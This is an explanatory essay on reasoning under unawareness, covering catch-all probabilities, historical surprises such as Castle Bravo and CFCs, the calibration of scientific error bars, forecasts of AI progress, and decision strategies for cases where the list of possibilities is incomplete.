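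Other researchers have returned to the question of how a person should allow for possibilities she still hasn't thought of. In the standard model described in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a person remains certain that the truth lies among her current beliefs, even if she has already abandoned one set of beliefs after another. The paper alters the model so that she can suspect something is missing without knowing what. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as the result of too little time to think, so a person can estimate how likely she is to have missed something and keep thinking until that is unlikely enough. This could work for the thirsty man only if he has already heard of diabetes.

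### Setting a catch-all and revising it

People can set a usable catch-all without settling these disputes. Suppose the pump team is investigating the unexplained episodes of low blood sugar in its trial, and has listed missed meals, faulty blood tests and a defective pump. It could proceed like this:

1. Add "something else" to the list.
2. Look through earlier investigations and count how often the true cause was missing from the first list. If it was missing in 4 cases out of 20, start the catch-all at about 0.2.
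3. Divide the remaining 0.8 among the listed explanations according to the evidence.
4. Write down what would make the catch-all larger or smaller.
5. When someone suggests a new explanation, work out how it relates to the old ones and whether it changes how they compare, and only then give it a credence.
6. Afterwards, set the catch-all again from the updated record, and never let it reach 0.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin recommend this kind of reasoning from past surprises. The team should use lists written at the time, not people's memories. It should also count unsolved cases separately, since their causes may or may not have been on the list. If the team has only a few past cases, Laplace's rule of succession will keep the catch-all's probability above 0. With no surprises in five investigations, for example, it gives 1/7, or about 0.14. For a long series of similar incidents,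 the Good–Turing estimate is a better starting point.

The past cases should be about as unfamiliar as the present one. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something, even if they can't predict what. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. It worked, but some other species introduced to the country to control pests did great harm. Someone proposing to release another species should base the probability she gives to unforeseen outcomes on all of those attempts, including the harmful ones. Similarly, a company making its first insulin pump should expect more surprises than one making its tenth.

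The probability of the catch-all should rise when none of the listed explanations fits the evidence well. Suppose most of the low-blood-sugar episodes happened while patients were travelling. If the team puts the chance of that at 0.1 under each listed explanation and at 0.3 under something else, the probability of the catch-all rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The 0.3 is a guess, so it is worth trying 0.2 and 0.5 as well. These give 0.33 and 0.56, and all three results are high enough to justify looking for other explanations.

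A thorough search that finds nothing should lower the catch-all probability, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find a missing cause if there was one. Suppose the team starts at 0.2 and asks an outside specialist who would spot a missing cause about half the time. If she finds none, the probability falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If she has the same training as the team and would miss the same things, it should hardly fall at all.

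Now a nurse suggests that low air pressure on planes could make a sound pump deliver too much insulin. The team can take the probability for this explanation from the catch-all, but it should also reconsider how likely a defective pump is compared with missed meals. It had considered a defect unlikely partly because the returned pumps worked normally on the ground. If some defects appear only at low pressure, those tests were weaker evidence than the team thought, and it should test the pumps again in a pressure chamber.

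## Errors and surprises in estimates of technological risk

The designers of an American hydrogen bomb discovered a gap in their knowledge on 1 March 1954, when they exploded it at Bikini in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

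### Castle Bravo

The usual explanation of the test, which was called Castle Bravo, concerns the bomb's fuel. This was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. As Brookings' *Castle Bravo* tells the story, 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers did not realise how much energy the fuel would release. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. The designers supposedly reasoned like this:

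1. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom splits and releases tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen.
2. Tritium fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy.
3. Lithium-7 produces no tritium worth counting.
4. So the yield depends on the lithium-6.

The third step is wrong for fast neutrons. When tritium and deuterium fuse, they release neutrons fast enough to break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, and that neutron can then make more tritium from lithium-6. On this account, the extra tritium more than doubled the yield.

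The designers could have found this out. According to Bates and Chadwick's *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to expect it to produce tritium. The first paper to report observing this reaction came from Los Alamos and appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate of how much tritium the reaction would produce was about a seventh of the modern figure, partly because it covered just one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate within 8% of the modern one, mostly from measurements that already existed. Apparently nobody had thought it urgent to ask how much tritium fast neutrons would make from lithium-7.

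But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say the usual explanation is false. When they simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known. The paper does not include the simulations, so outsiders can't check them, but the agreement between two laboratories makes the usual explanation hard to defend.

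The error in the estimate for lithium-7 probably did not cause the surprise, though scientists had good reason to suspect it. After the test, they looked for something they had missed and found a real gap, since their estimate rose more than sixfold between March and July. People believed this explanation for about seventy years, and it appeared even in Los Alamos's own documents. Investigators who stop at the first gap they find may miss the one that caused the error.

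The planners could also have asked, without knowing anything about lithium, what would happen if the yield were twice what they expected. From the answer, they could have worked out how large an area to clear, whatever the reason for the error.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1930s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people, catch fire or explode if they leaked. A team at General Motors led by Thomas Midgley replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing. CFCs were much safer on every hazard people considered at the time. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reports that annual production of the two main kinds rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

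That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a different chain of reasoning:

1. Because CFCs react with almost nothing, they survive in the lower atmosphere for 40 to 150 years.
2. This gives them time to drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.
3. Ultraviolet light there splits the CFCs and frees chlorine atoms.
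4. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the process unchanged, so it can destroy many more.

The fourth step takes two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

So the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them dangerous to the ozone layer.

Midgley's team could hardly have known this. Scientists had only just worked out how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, and nobody had an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the air. By the early 1970s the necessary facts were available, but different people had them. Some scientists feared that exhaust from supersonic aircraft and rockets would damage the ozone layer, and had considered chlorine from the planned space shuttle. Meanwhile the British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air all the way to the Antarctic. He wanted to use them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres,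 and a funding panel had turned him down because it thought nobody could measure such tiny amounts.

Rowland read Lovelock's results and suggested that Molina find out what happened to the CFCs. The work took four months, almost all of it in the library, because other people had already published the data they needed. Makers of CFCs had not pursued the question of where the gas goes after it leaks. Schummer thinks that chemists felt they understood CFCs completely because the molecules are so simple, and that none of them imagined that harm to ozone could be a property of a compound.

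The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies of technological hazards, also dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974, though it allows that some may think earlier clues were missed. Nobody could have foreseen the harm in some of its cases, but in others people ignored clear warnings, so a disaster, like a cost overrun, isn't evidence of an unknown unknown.

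Molina and Rowland knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere because too little was known about them. This was a known unknown, but they could not tell how much it mattered. Those reactions turned out to cause the ozone hole, in which up to half of the ozone over the Antarctic disappears each spring. Molina and Rowland therefore missed the most dramatic loss, even though they predicted faster worldwide losses than scientists later measured.

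British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. A NASA satellite had been recording low ozone values there for years, but the people handling the data seem to have mistaken them for measurement errors. The mistake is hard to avoid because most strange readings are errors. It would have helped to keep a list of the rejected readings and check whether they came from the same place and season.

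### Scientists' error bars

These two cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often experts are surprised. Measuring that requires a record that includes the successes. Physics has one going back over a century, because physicists publish measurements with error bars and later scientists measure the same quantities more precisely.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, who also worked on the car fault-tree experiment, used this record in their 1986 paper *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, which covers quantities such as the speed of light. They counted a new result as a surprise if it differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation that the earlier scientists had stated. If those stated errors had been right and had followed a bell curve, about 2% of new results would have been surprises. *The Expected Value of Information and the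 Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) puts the actual rate between about 10% and 40%. Physicists' error bars thus tended to be too narrow, much like the ranges that students gave for trivia questions.

A much larger study found the same thing in other fields. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The table shows how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than two, three or five times their combined standard error:

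| | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Differences of more than two standard errors were about four times as common in most fields as they would be if errors followed a bell curve, but differences of more than five were tens of thousands of times as common. So a bell curve may be adequate for everyday errors but useless for estimating the chance of a very large one.

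The last row covers comparisons in which laboratories measured the same thing without knowing what answer to expect. Their results disagreed most often, which may mean that scientists elsewhere are more inclined to accept results close to the expected value. But the laboratories also varied a great deal in quality. National laboratories comparing important measurement standards did better, though 6.2% of their results still differed by more than five standard errors.

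Some of these errors come from things nobody had thought of. For its first five years, the electron collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gave slightly wrong values for the mass of the Z boson particle because of local trains. Electric current leaked from the railway lines, flowed along the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnets. The physicists discovered this only after better monitoring showed unexpected changes in the magnetic field. Bailey points out that scientists look for such problems by repeating measurements under different conditions, but they can never change everything at once. For example, repeating the measurement with a different instrument in the same tunnel might not have revealed the trains' effect.

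### From measurements to forecasts

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter wanted to use past errors to correct new estimates. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), he assumed that the true standard deviation is at least as large as the stated one and often larger, by an amount that varies from case to case. A number u represents how much larger it tends to be. He estimated u from old physical measurements, United Nations population forecasts made in 1972 for 1985, and American energy forecasts made in the 1980s for 1990.

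| | u | Chance of an error above 2 stated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct error bars | 0 | 5% |
| Physical measurements | About 1 | About 25% |
| Population and energy forecasts | About 3 | Almost 50% |

Bailey's figures for physics are a little lower than 25%, but still several times what they should be. More experience didn't seem to help the energy forecasters. Their 1987 forecasts for 1990 were somewhat closer than their 1983 ones, but they had also narrowed their ranges, so the true values fell outside them just as often.

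The energy forecasters gave low and high values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, and the figures for forecasts depend on Shlyakhter's assumption that this probability was 68%. If the forecasters meant only to illustrate two scenarios, some of the overconfidence came from readers who took the range too seriously. Shlyakhter also left out 31 countries with extreme errors, caused for example by unexpected migration, and about a quarter of the energy forecasts, whose errors were more than 100 times the stated uncertainty. Some of those ranges may have been absurdly narrow, but leaving out the largest errors is questionable in a study of surprises, and it probably makes his estimates too low.

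Shlyakhter applied the method to a 1989 forecast that the sea would rise 33 cm by 2050, with an error of 32 cm. He put the chance of a rise above 150 cm at 5 in a million on a bell curve, but at 1.8% with u set at 1. These numbers don't quite match the forecast he quotes. If 32 cm is one standard deviation, the bell curve gives about 1 in 8,000 and his correction gives about 3%. Either way, allowing for modest doubt about the error bar raises the estimated chance of such a rise hundreds or thousands of times, while the central forecast stays the same.

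A general correction like this is crude because it treats careful and careless studies alike. Shlyakhter advises analysts to state the correction separately, so that anyone who knows a study is unusually good can remove it.

### Correcting for a flawed analysis

Wider error bars don't help when an analysis is wrong from the start, as when a bomb designer leaves out a reaction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for this. They point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The total risk is:

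total risk = risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound + risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed. The second term works like a catch-all for such flaws, since nobody has to specify them. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would hardly have changed it, so the method matters mainly for very small stated risks.

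Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- The theory may be wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity also heats it.
- The model may leave something out. Their example is the old explanation of Castle Bravo, which itself now seems to be wrong.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

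Small chances of error can add up over a long argument, as in a safety analysis of a collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

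The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held. A flawed safety argument often has a true conclusion, and estimates of the risk if an analysis is flawed should take that into account.

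### Whether the numbers are just guesses

One objection to the correction is that two of its numbers are guesses. There is some evidence for one of them, the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of doses wrong. These errors are only loosely comparable to flaws in a physics report, but they make a flaw rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

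The risk if the analysis is flawed is harder to estimate, and it can change the answer a great deal. For a stated risk of one in a billion:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

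The first and last totals differ by a factor of 5,000, so the correction is much more useful for showing that a stated risk is unreliable than for replacing it. One way to choose the uncertain number is to estimate how likely the catastrophe would have seemed without the report. The record of past impacts would give a reasonable estimate for an asteroid strike, but there may be little evidence to use for a new kind of experiment.

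People who refuse to guess and accept one in a billion at face value are still guessing, because they in effect assume that the report can't be wrong or that a mistake in it would make no difference. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who manage risks routinely have to rely on rough expert judgments. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. This is a good answer to the objection as long as people report a range of results, like those in the table, instead of presenting one in a million as a new measurement.

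Doubts about an analysis could lower a risk estimate of 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's newer Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the number is only the probability of disaster if the physics is right.

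Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the total risk is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The best way to reduce the chance of a fatal flaw is to add arguments that don't depend on each other. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has three:

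1. Any tiny black holes it made should evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would then already have shown that they are harmless.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, then either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or natural ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

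If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be 1 in a billion. But the arguments share some of their physics and their authors, so the real chance is higher. Two software reviewers with the same training can't be treated as independent either.

### What forecasters expected of AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are a more recent test of expert judgment, because forecasters wrote down probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

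By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Three concerned tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Another asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

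| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since a forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably get all four wrong. The superforecasters' errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Their probabilities would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four outcomes happening only if the outcomes had been independent.

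The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air than there was. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields, and the AI specialists happened to work in one where optimism was justified.

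The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but a median can't correct an error that most forecasters share.

### Repeated surprises in the same direction

The institute now surveys experts regularly, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad result, 277 experts answered the second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The survey included a question on how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard mathematics problems. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the experts' forecast as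 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

A single early solution can't show that a 20% forecast was bad, because events with a 20% chance happen a fifth of the time. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence, and the tournament's forecasts had already been too low on all four AI questions. Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain that people can expect new evidence to change their minds but shouldn't be able to predict which way, so forecasters who keep having to raise their estimates should have raised them further to begin with.

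The panel repeats some questions, so after several rounds anyone will be able to check whether the answers drift steadily in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat of a question from the summer of 2025, on how AI will have affected society by 2040.

The panel's forecasters also disagree a lot, so someone who reads only the median forecasts will think the experts know more than they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts of progress were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030. According to Bazir, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts.

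### Possibilities that nobody listed

The Olympiad result surprised many forecasters, but it wasn't an unknown unknown for them, because the organisers had asked about it. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 2.3%, which was too low. A record of past forecasts can help correct this kind of error.

Like a calibration test, a forecasting score covers only the questions somebody asked. A forecasting tournament on refrigerants in 1935 would probably have included questions about how many people CFCs would poison and how many fires they would cause. A forecaster who answered "almost none" to both would have scored very well, but her score would not have measured whether she foresaw the damage to the ozone layer. Similarly, a forecaster could predict every AI test score correctly and still miss the most important effect of AI if nobody had thought to ask about it.

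Tournament organisers could use a record of past omissions to estimate how much their questions leave out, just as the pump team used one to set its catch-all. Each year, people who had not seen the questions could list the most important developments in AI, and the organisers could count how many of these the questions had covered.

### Near-term misses and long-run risk

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, about which there is wide disagreement. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on these dangers. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

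The misses are evidence against one reason for a low estimate. A sceptic who thought AI was safe because it would remain weak for decades should now be more worried. But a sceptic may instead believe that people will keep powerful AI under control, or that even a hostile AI could not kill everyone. High scores in mathematics are little evidence for or against either belief. The misses also don't show that the 20% estimate is right, since someone can be correct about the speed of progress and wrong about its consequences.

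The tournament's data don't show which group to trust. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-run risks. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the questions covered only about three years and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. More results will arrive in 2030. The 22 participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. This is a better test than general accuracy because each side says in advance what would count against its view.

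Correcting for flawed analyses changes the sceptics' estimate proportionally much more than the concerned group's. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of having reasoned badly, and the risk in that case is 5%. The sceptics' estimate then rises fivefold, from 0.12% to about 0.6%, while the concerned group's falls from 20% to 18.5%. If the sceptics had already allowed for their own mistakes, this correction would count the same doubt twice. If they hadn't, 0.12% is too low even by their own reasoning. The corrected estimates still differ by a factor of about thirty.

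## Deciding when you know your list is incomplete

A company that sees about a 10% chance that its insulin pump has a fault missing from its list still has to decide whether to sell the pump. It can't repair a fault that nobody has thought of, but it can choose how much to risk and how hard its decision will be to reverse.

### Trying a small version first

Suppose a national launch will earn $10 million if nothing goes wrong, but an unlisted problem would leave the company $60 million worse off. For $2 million it could first run a pilot with a few hundred patients. If there is a problem, the pilot will reveal it half the time, and the company can then drop the pump at no further loss. With a 10% chance of a problem, the average results in millions are:

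going ahead = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

piloting first = 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 − 2 = 4

| Chance of a problem | Going ahead | Piloting first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 15% | −0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | −4 | 0 |

The pilot avoids a $60 million loss in half the cases where there is a problem, so it pays for itself when the chance of a problem is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. Above 20%, the company should drop the pump without a pilot. The company doesn't need a precise figure for the catch-all, because any estimate from 7% to 20% favors running the pilot.

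The chance that the pilot will reveal the problem matters just as much. If that chance were a quarter instead of a half, and the chance of a problem were 10%, the pilot would save $1.5 million on average, which is less than it costs. The company should recruit people who travel, swim and play sport, because a pilot in which nobody flies can't reveal a fault that appears only in aeroplanes.

Some problems appear only at full scale. No trial with a thousand refrigerators would have shown that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a current example, solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes have done something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change.

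A pilot project is useful only if the company can still stop afterwards. Some trials can't be reversed, such as releasing a moth to eat a cactus. Keeping the choice open usually requires giving something up, as when a family moving to a new town rents for a year before buying a house. The company must also be willing to stop, which may be hard once it has hired a sales team.

### Waiting, margins, spreading and alarms

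The company could also wait, which helps if someone will learn something in the meantime, for example because a rival is already selling a similar pump. If nobody is testing anything like it, the list may be just as incomplete a year later, and patients will have spent the year without the pump. Steele and Stefánsson cite a proof by John Quiggin that, in his model, becoming aware of new possibilities is worth more to people who are more averse to risk. A company that a recall would bankrupt should therefore be willing to pay more for a pilot, or wait longer, than the averages above suggest.

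A safety margin limits the damage from one kind of failure, whatever the cause, but can make another kind more likely. If an insulin pump holds less insulin, the largest possible overdose is smaller, whether bubbles, software or a cracked seal causes it. However, the wearer has to refill the pump more often, which gives her more chances to make a mistake, and she is more likely to run out.

Spreading the stakes means relying on more than one thing. Suppose a hospital uses a single brand of pump, which has a 5% chance of a recall this year. If it splits its patients between two brands with that same risk and the recalls are independent, the chance of losing every pump falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing half of them rises from zero to 9.5%. The average loss stays the same, so spreading is worthwhile when losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half, as it would be for a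 hospital with few spares. But the hospital has to train its nurses on two devices, and both may contain the same faulty part.

Finally, the company can decide in advance what would make it think again. It can watch for a problem's effects without knowing the cause. Suppose it normally receives an average of one report of unexplained low blood sugar a month, and the episodes are independent. An alarm set at three reports in a month would go off by chance about once a year, and one set at five about once in 23 years. But if a hidden fault tripled the usual rate, the first alarm would catch it within a month 58% of the time and the second only 18% of the time. The team has to trade false alarms against slow detection, and it should set the threshold before the launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the episodes away.

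### Planning for your own surprises

Steele and Stefánsson compare this to defensive driving. A driver can't see every pothole, but she can drive so that hitting one is less serious. They argue that ordinary decision theory can accommodate such caution if it includes a catch-all for what the person suspects she is missing.

Suppose a minister thinks solar geoengineering would be worth 10 in every scenario she can list, and doing nothing would be worth 0. She gives a 10% probability to the catch-all, which covers the outcomes she hasn't listed, and decides against geoengineering. If she is choosing by average value, she must expect the unlisted outcomes to be worse than −90 on average, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Her caution is consistent, and her colleagues can ask whether −90 is reasonable.

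Karni and Vierø, who proposed reverse Bayesianism, suggest that the value people place on a catch-all shows how much they like being surprised. This makes sense for someone going to a film festival hoping to discover a new kind of film. For the minister, Steele and Stefánsson recommend looking at how unforeseen effects of major technologies have turned out. That seems right, since how much she likes surprises doesn't affect what the particles will do.

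Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move their estimates, and Steele and Stefánsson apply the same rule to thinking of new possibilities. If nothing else about a person will change, her credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Suppose she gives 0.4 to sunshine tomorrow, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather she hasn't thought of. The rule allows her to expect that once she thinks of it, her credence in sunshine will be 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chances, because these average 0.4. But if she expects it to fall whatever she thinks of, she should lower it now. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knew her credences could offer her a series of bets that each looked fair to her but together guaranteed a loss.

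They apply a similar rule to preferences. A manager who predicts that she would oppose a launch if she knew what she was missing should oppose it already. The rule doesn't apply if the experience will change her in other ways, for example by changing her basic values. It also requires her to have some idea of how her opinion might change, which she often won't. But if she has regretted her last five launches because of things she hadn't considered, she has good reason to apply it to the sixth.

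### Plans that do tolerably well in many scenarios

When people can't agree on probabilities, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well in many scenarios instead of the one with the best average result. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan in many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and then revise the plan and test it again.

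Suppose a town is worried about its water supply. It can do nothing, build a reservoir now, or save water and build only if the river falls below a set level. The table shows what each plan would cost in three climates, in millions of dollars, including the cost of any shortage:

| Plan | Wet | Average | Dry | Most it could exceed the cheapest plan by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
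| Build now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Save water, build if the river falls | 10 | 15 | 60 | 10 |

The third plan is never the cheapest, but its cost is always within $10 million of the cheapest. The town can choose it without agreeing on how likely a dry climate is. But if the town had good evidence that the climate would almost certainly be wet, doing nothing would be cheaper on average.

Real studies use far more than three scenarios. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the software can sort hundreds to millions of them into a few groups that people can think about. They suggest such methods are useful when later discoveries only fill in details of scenarios the planners already considered. The methods fail if a discovery changes how the plans compare or is of a kind nobody expected. A model of rainfall and demand could produce a million scenarios and still not include a chemical spill that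 poisons the river. The third plan might do badly after such a spill, since the town would still depend on the river.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

A town mostly has to consider its own residents over a few decades. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, for all time, faces far more effects that she can't foresee. She may therefore have no idea which of her options is best, a worry philosophers call cluelessness.

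One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) shows that this is true in one sense and false in another. Her example is a man who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people they meet, until somebody conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is partly a result of the man's stopping to help.

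These actual effects almost certainly won't cancel out. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and steps left or right after each toss, she will end up about 80 steps from where she started, on average. Similarly, as more good and bad effects accumulate, their total tends to move further from zero.

But the man has to decide before he knows the effects. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. He should give the two stories equal credence, so they make no difference to which act is better on average. The philosopher James Lenman objects that giving possibilities equal credence for lack of evidence can lead to contradictions, depending on how one divides them up. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle of giving equal credence doesn't always hold. In this case, the stories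 match so exactly that it would be arbitrary to favour either.

In other cases the stories don't match. Charity evaluators recommend paying for bednets mostly because they prevent young children from dying of malaria. But saving children also affects the size of the population, since they may grow up to have children and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good or bad, and the effect could outweigh the lives saved. Greaves says that nobody knows how to weigh these arguments, and that this is no reason to treat them as equal.

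*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. The line between the two kinds of case may well be blurred, but there is evidence for the arguments about population and none for the story about the dictator.

A person who can't settle on one credence may use a range of them. Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every credence in the range. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that this plausible rule conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources. If the long-run effects of bednets could be either very good or very bad, the rule doesn't favour donating to them over spending the money on something else.

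### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, takes this further. He argues that when people consider all the consequences of their acts, they leave out so many possibilities, and understand the rest so vaguely, that they can't say which of two strategies is better. A summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

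1. To prefer one act for its total consequences, a person needs reason to think that an ideal reasoner, who could add them all up, would rate it higher.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too vague, she has no such reason.
3. Her understanding of the total consequences of any act is that vague.

He still thinks people have reasons to be honest and compassionate. He also accepts that they can compare plans on a smaller scale if they understand how the plans work and have often succeeded in similar situations. The pump company can therefore still judge what is good for its patients.

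DiGiovanni responds to the claim that unknown effects cancel out by arguing that discovering one new effect would change what a person thinks about the others and upset the balance. A commenter on the original post replies that the person should then simply update her estimate. The commenter is right, because someone who knows nothing about a coin can reasonably give heads a probability of 0.5 even though she expects the first few tosses to change her mind. DiGiovanni has a stronger argument when he says that people already have reasons on both sides, as with population, and no grounds for thinking that these reasons balance exactly.

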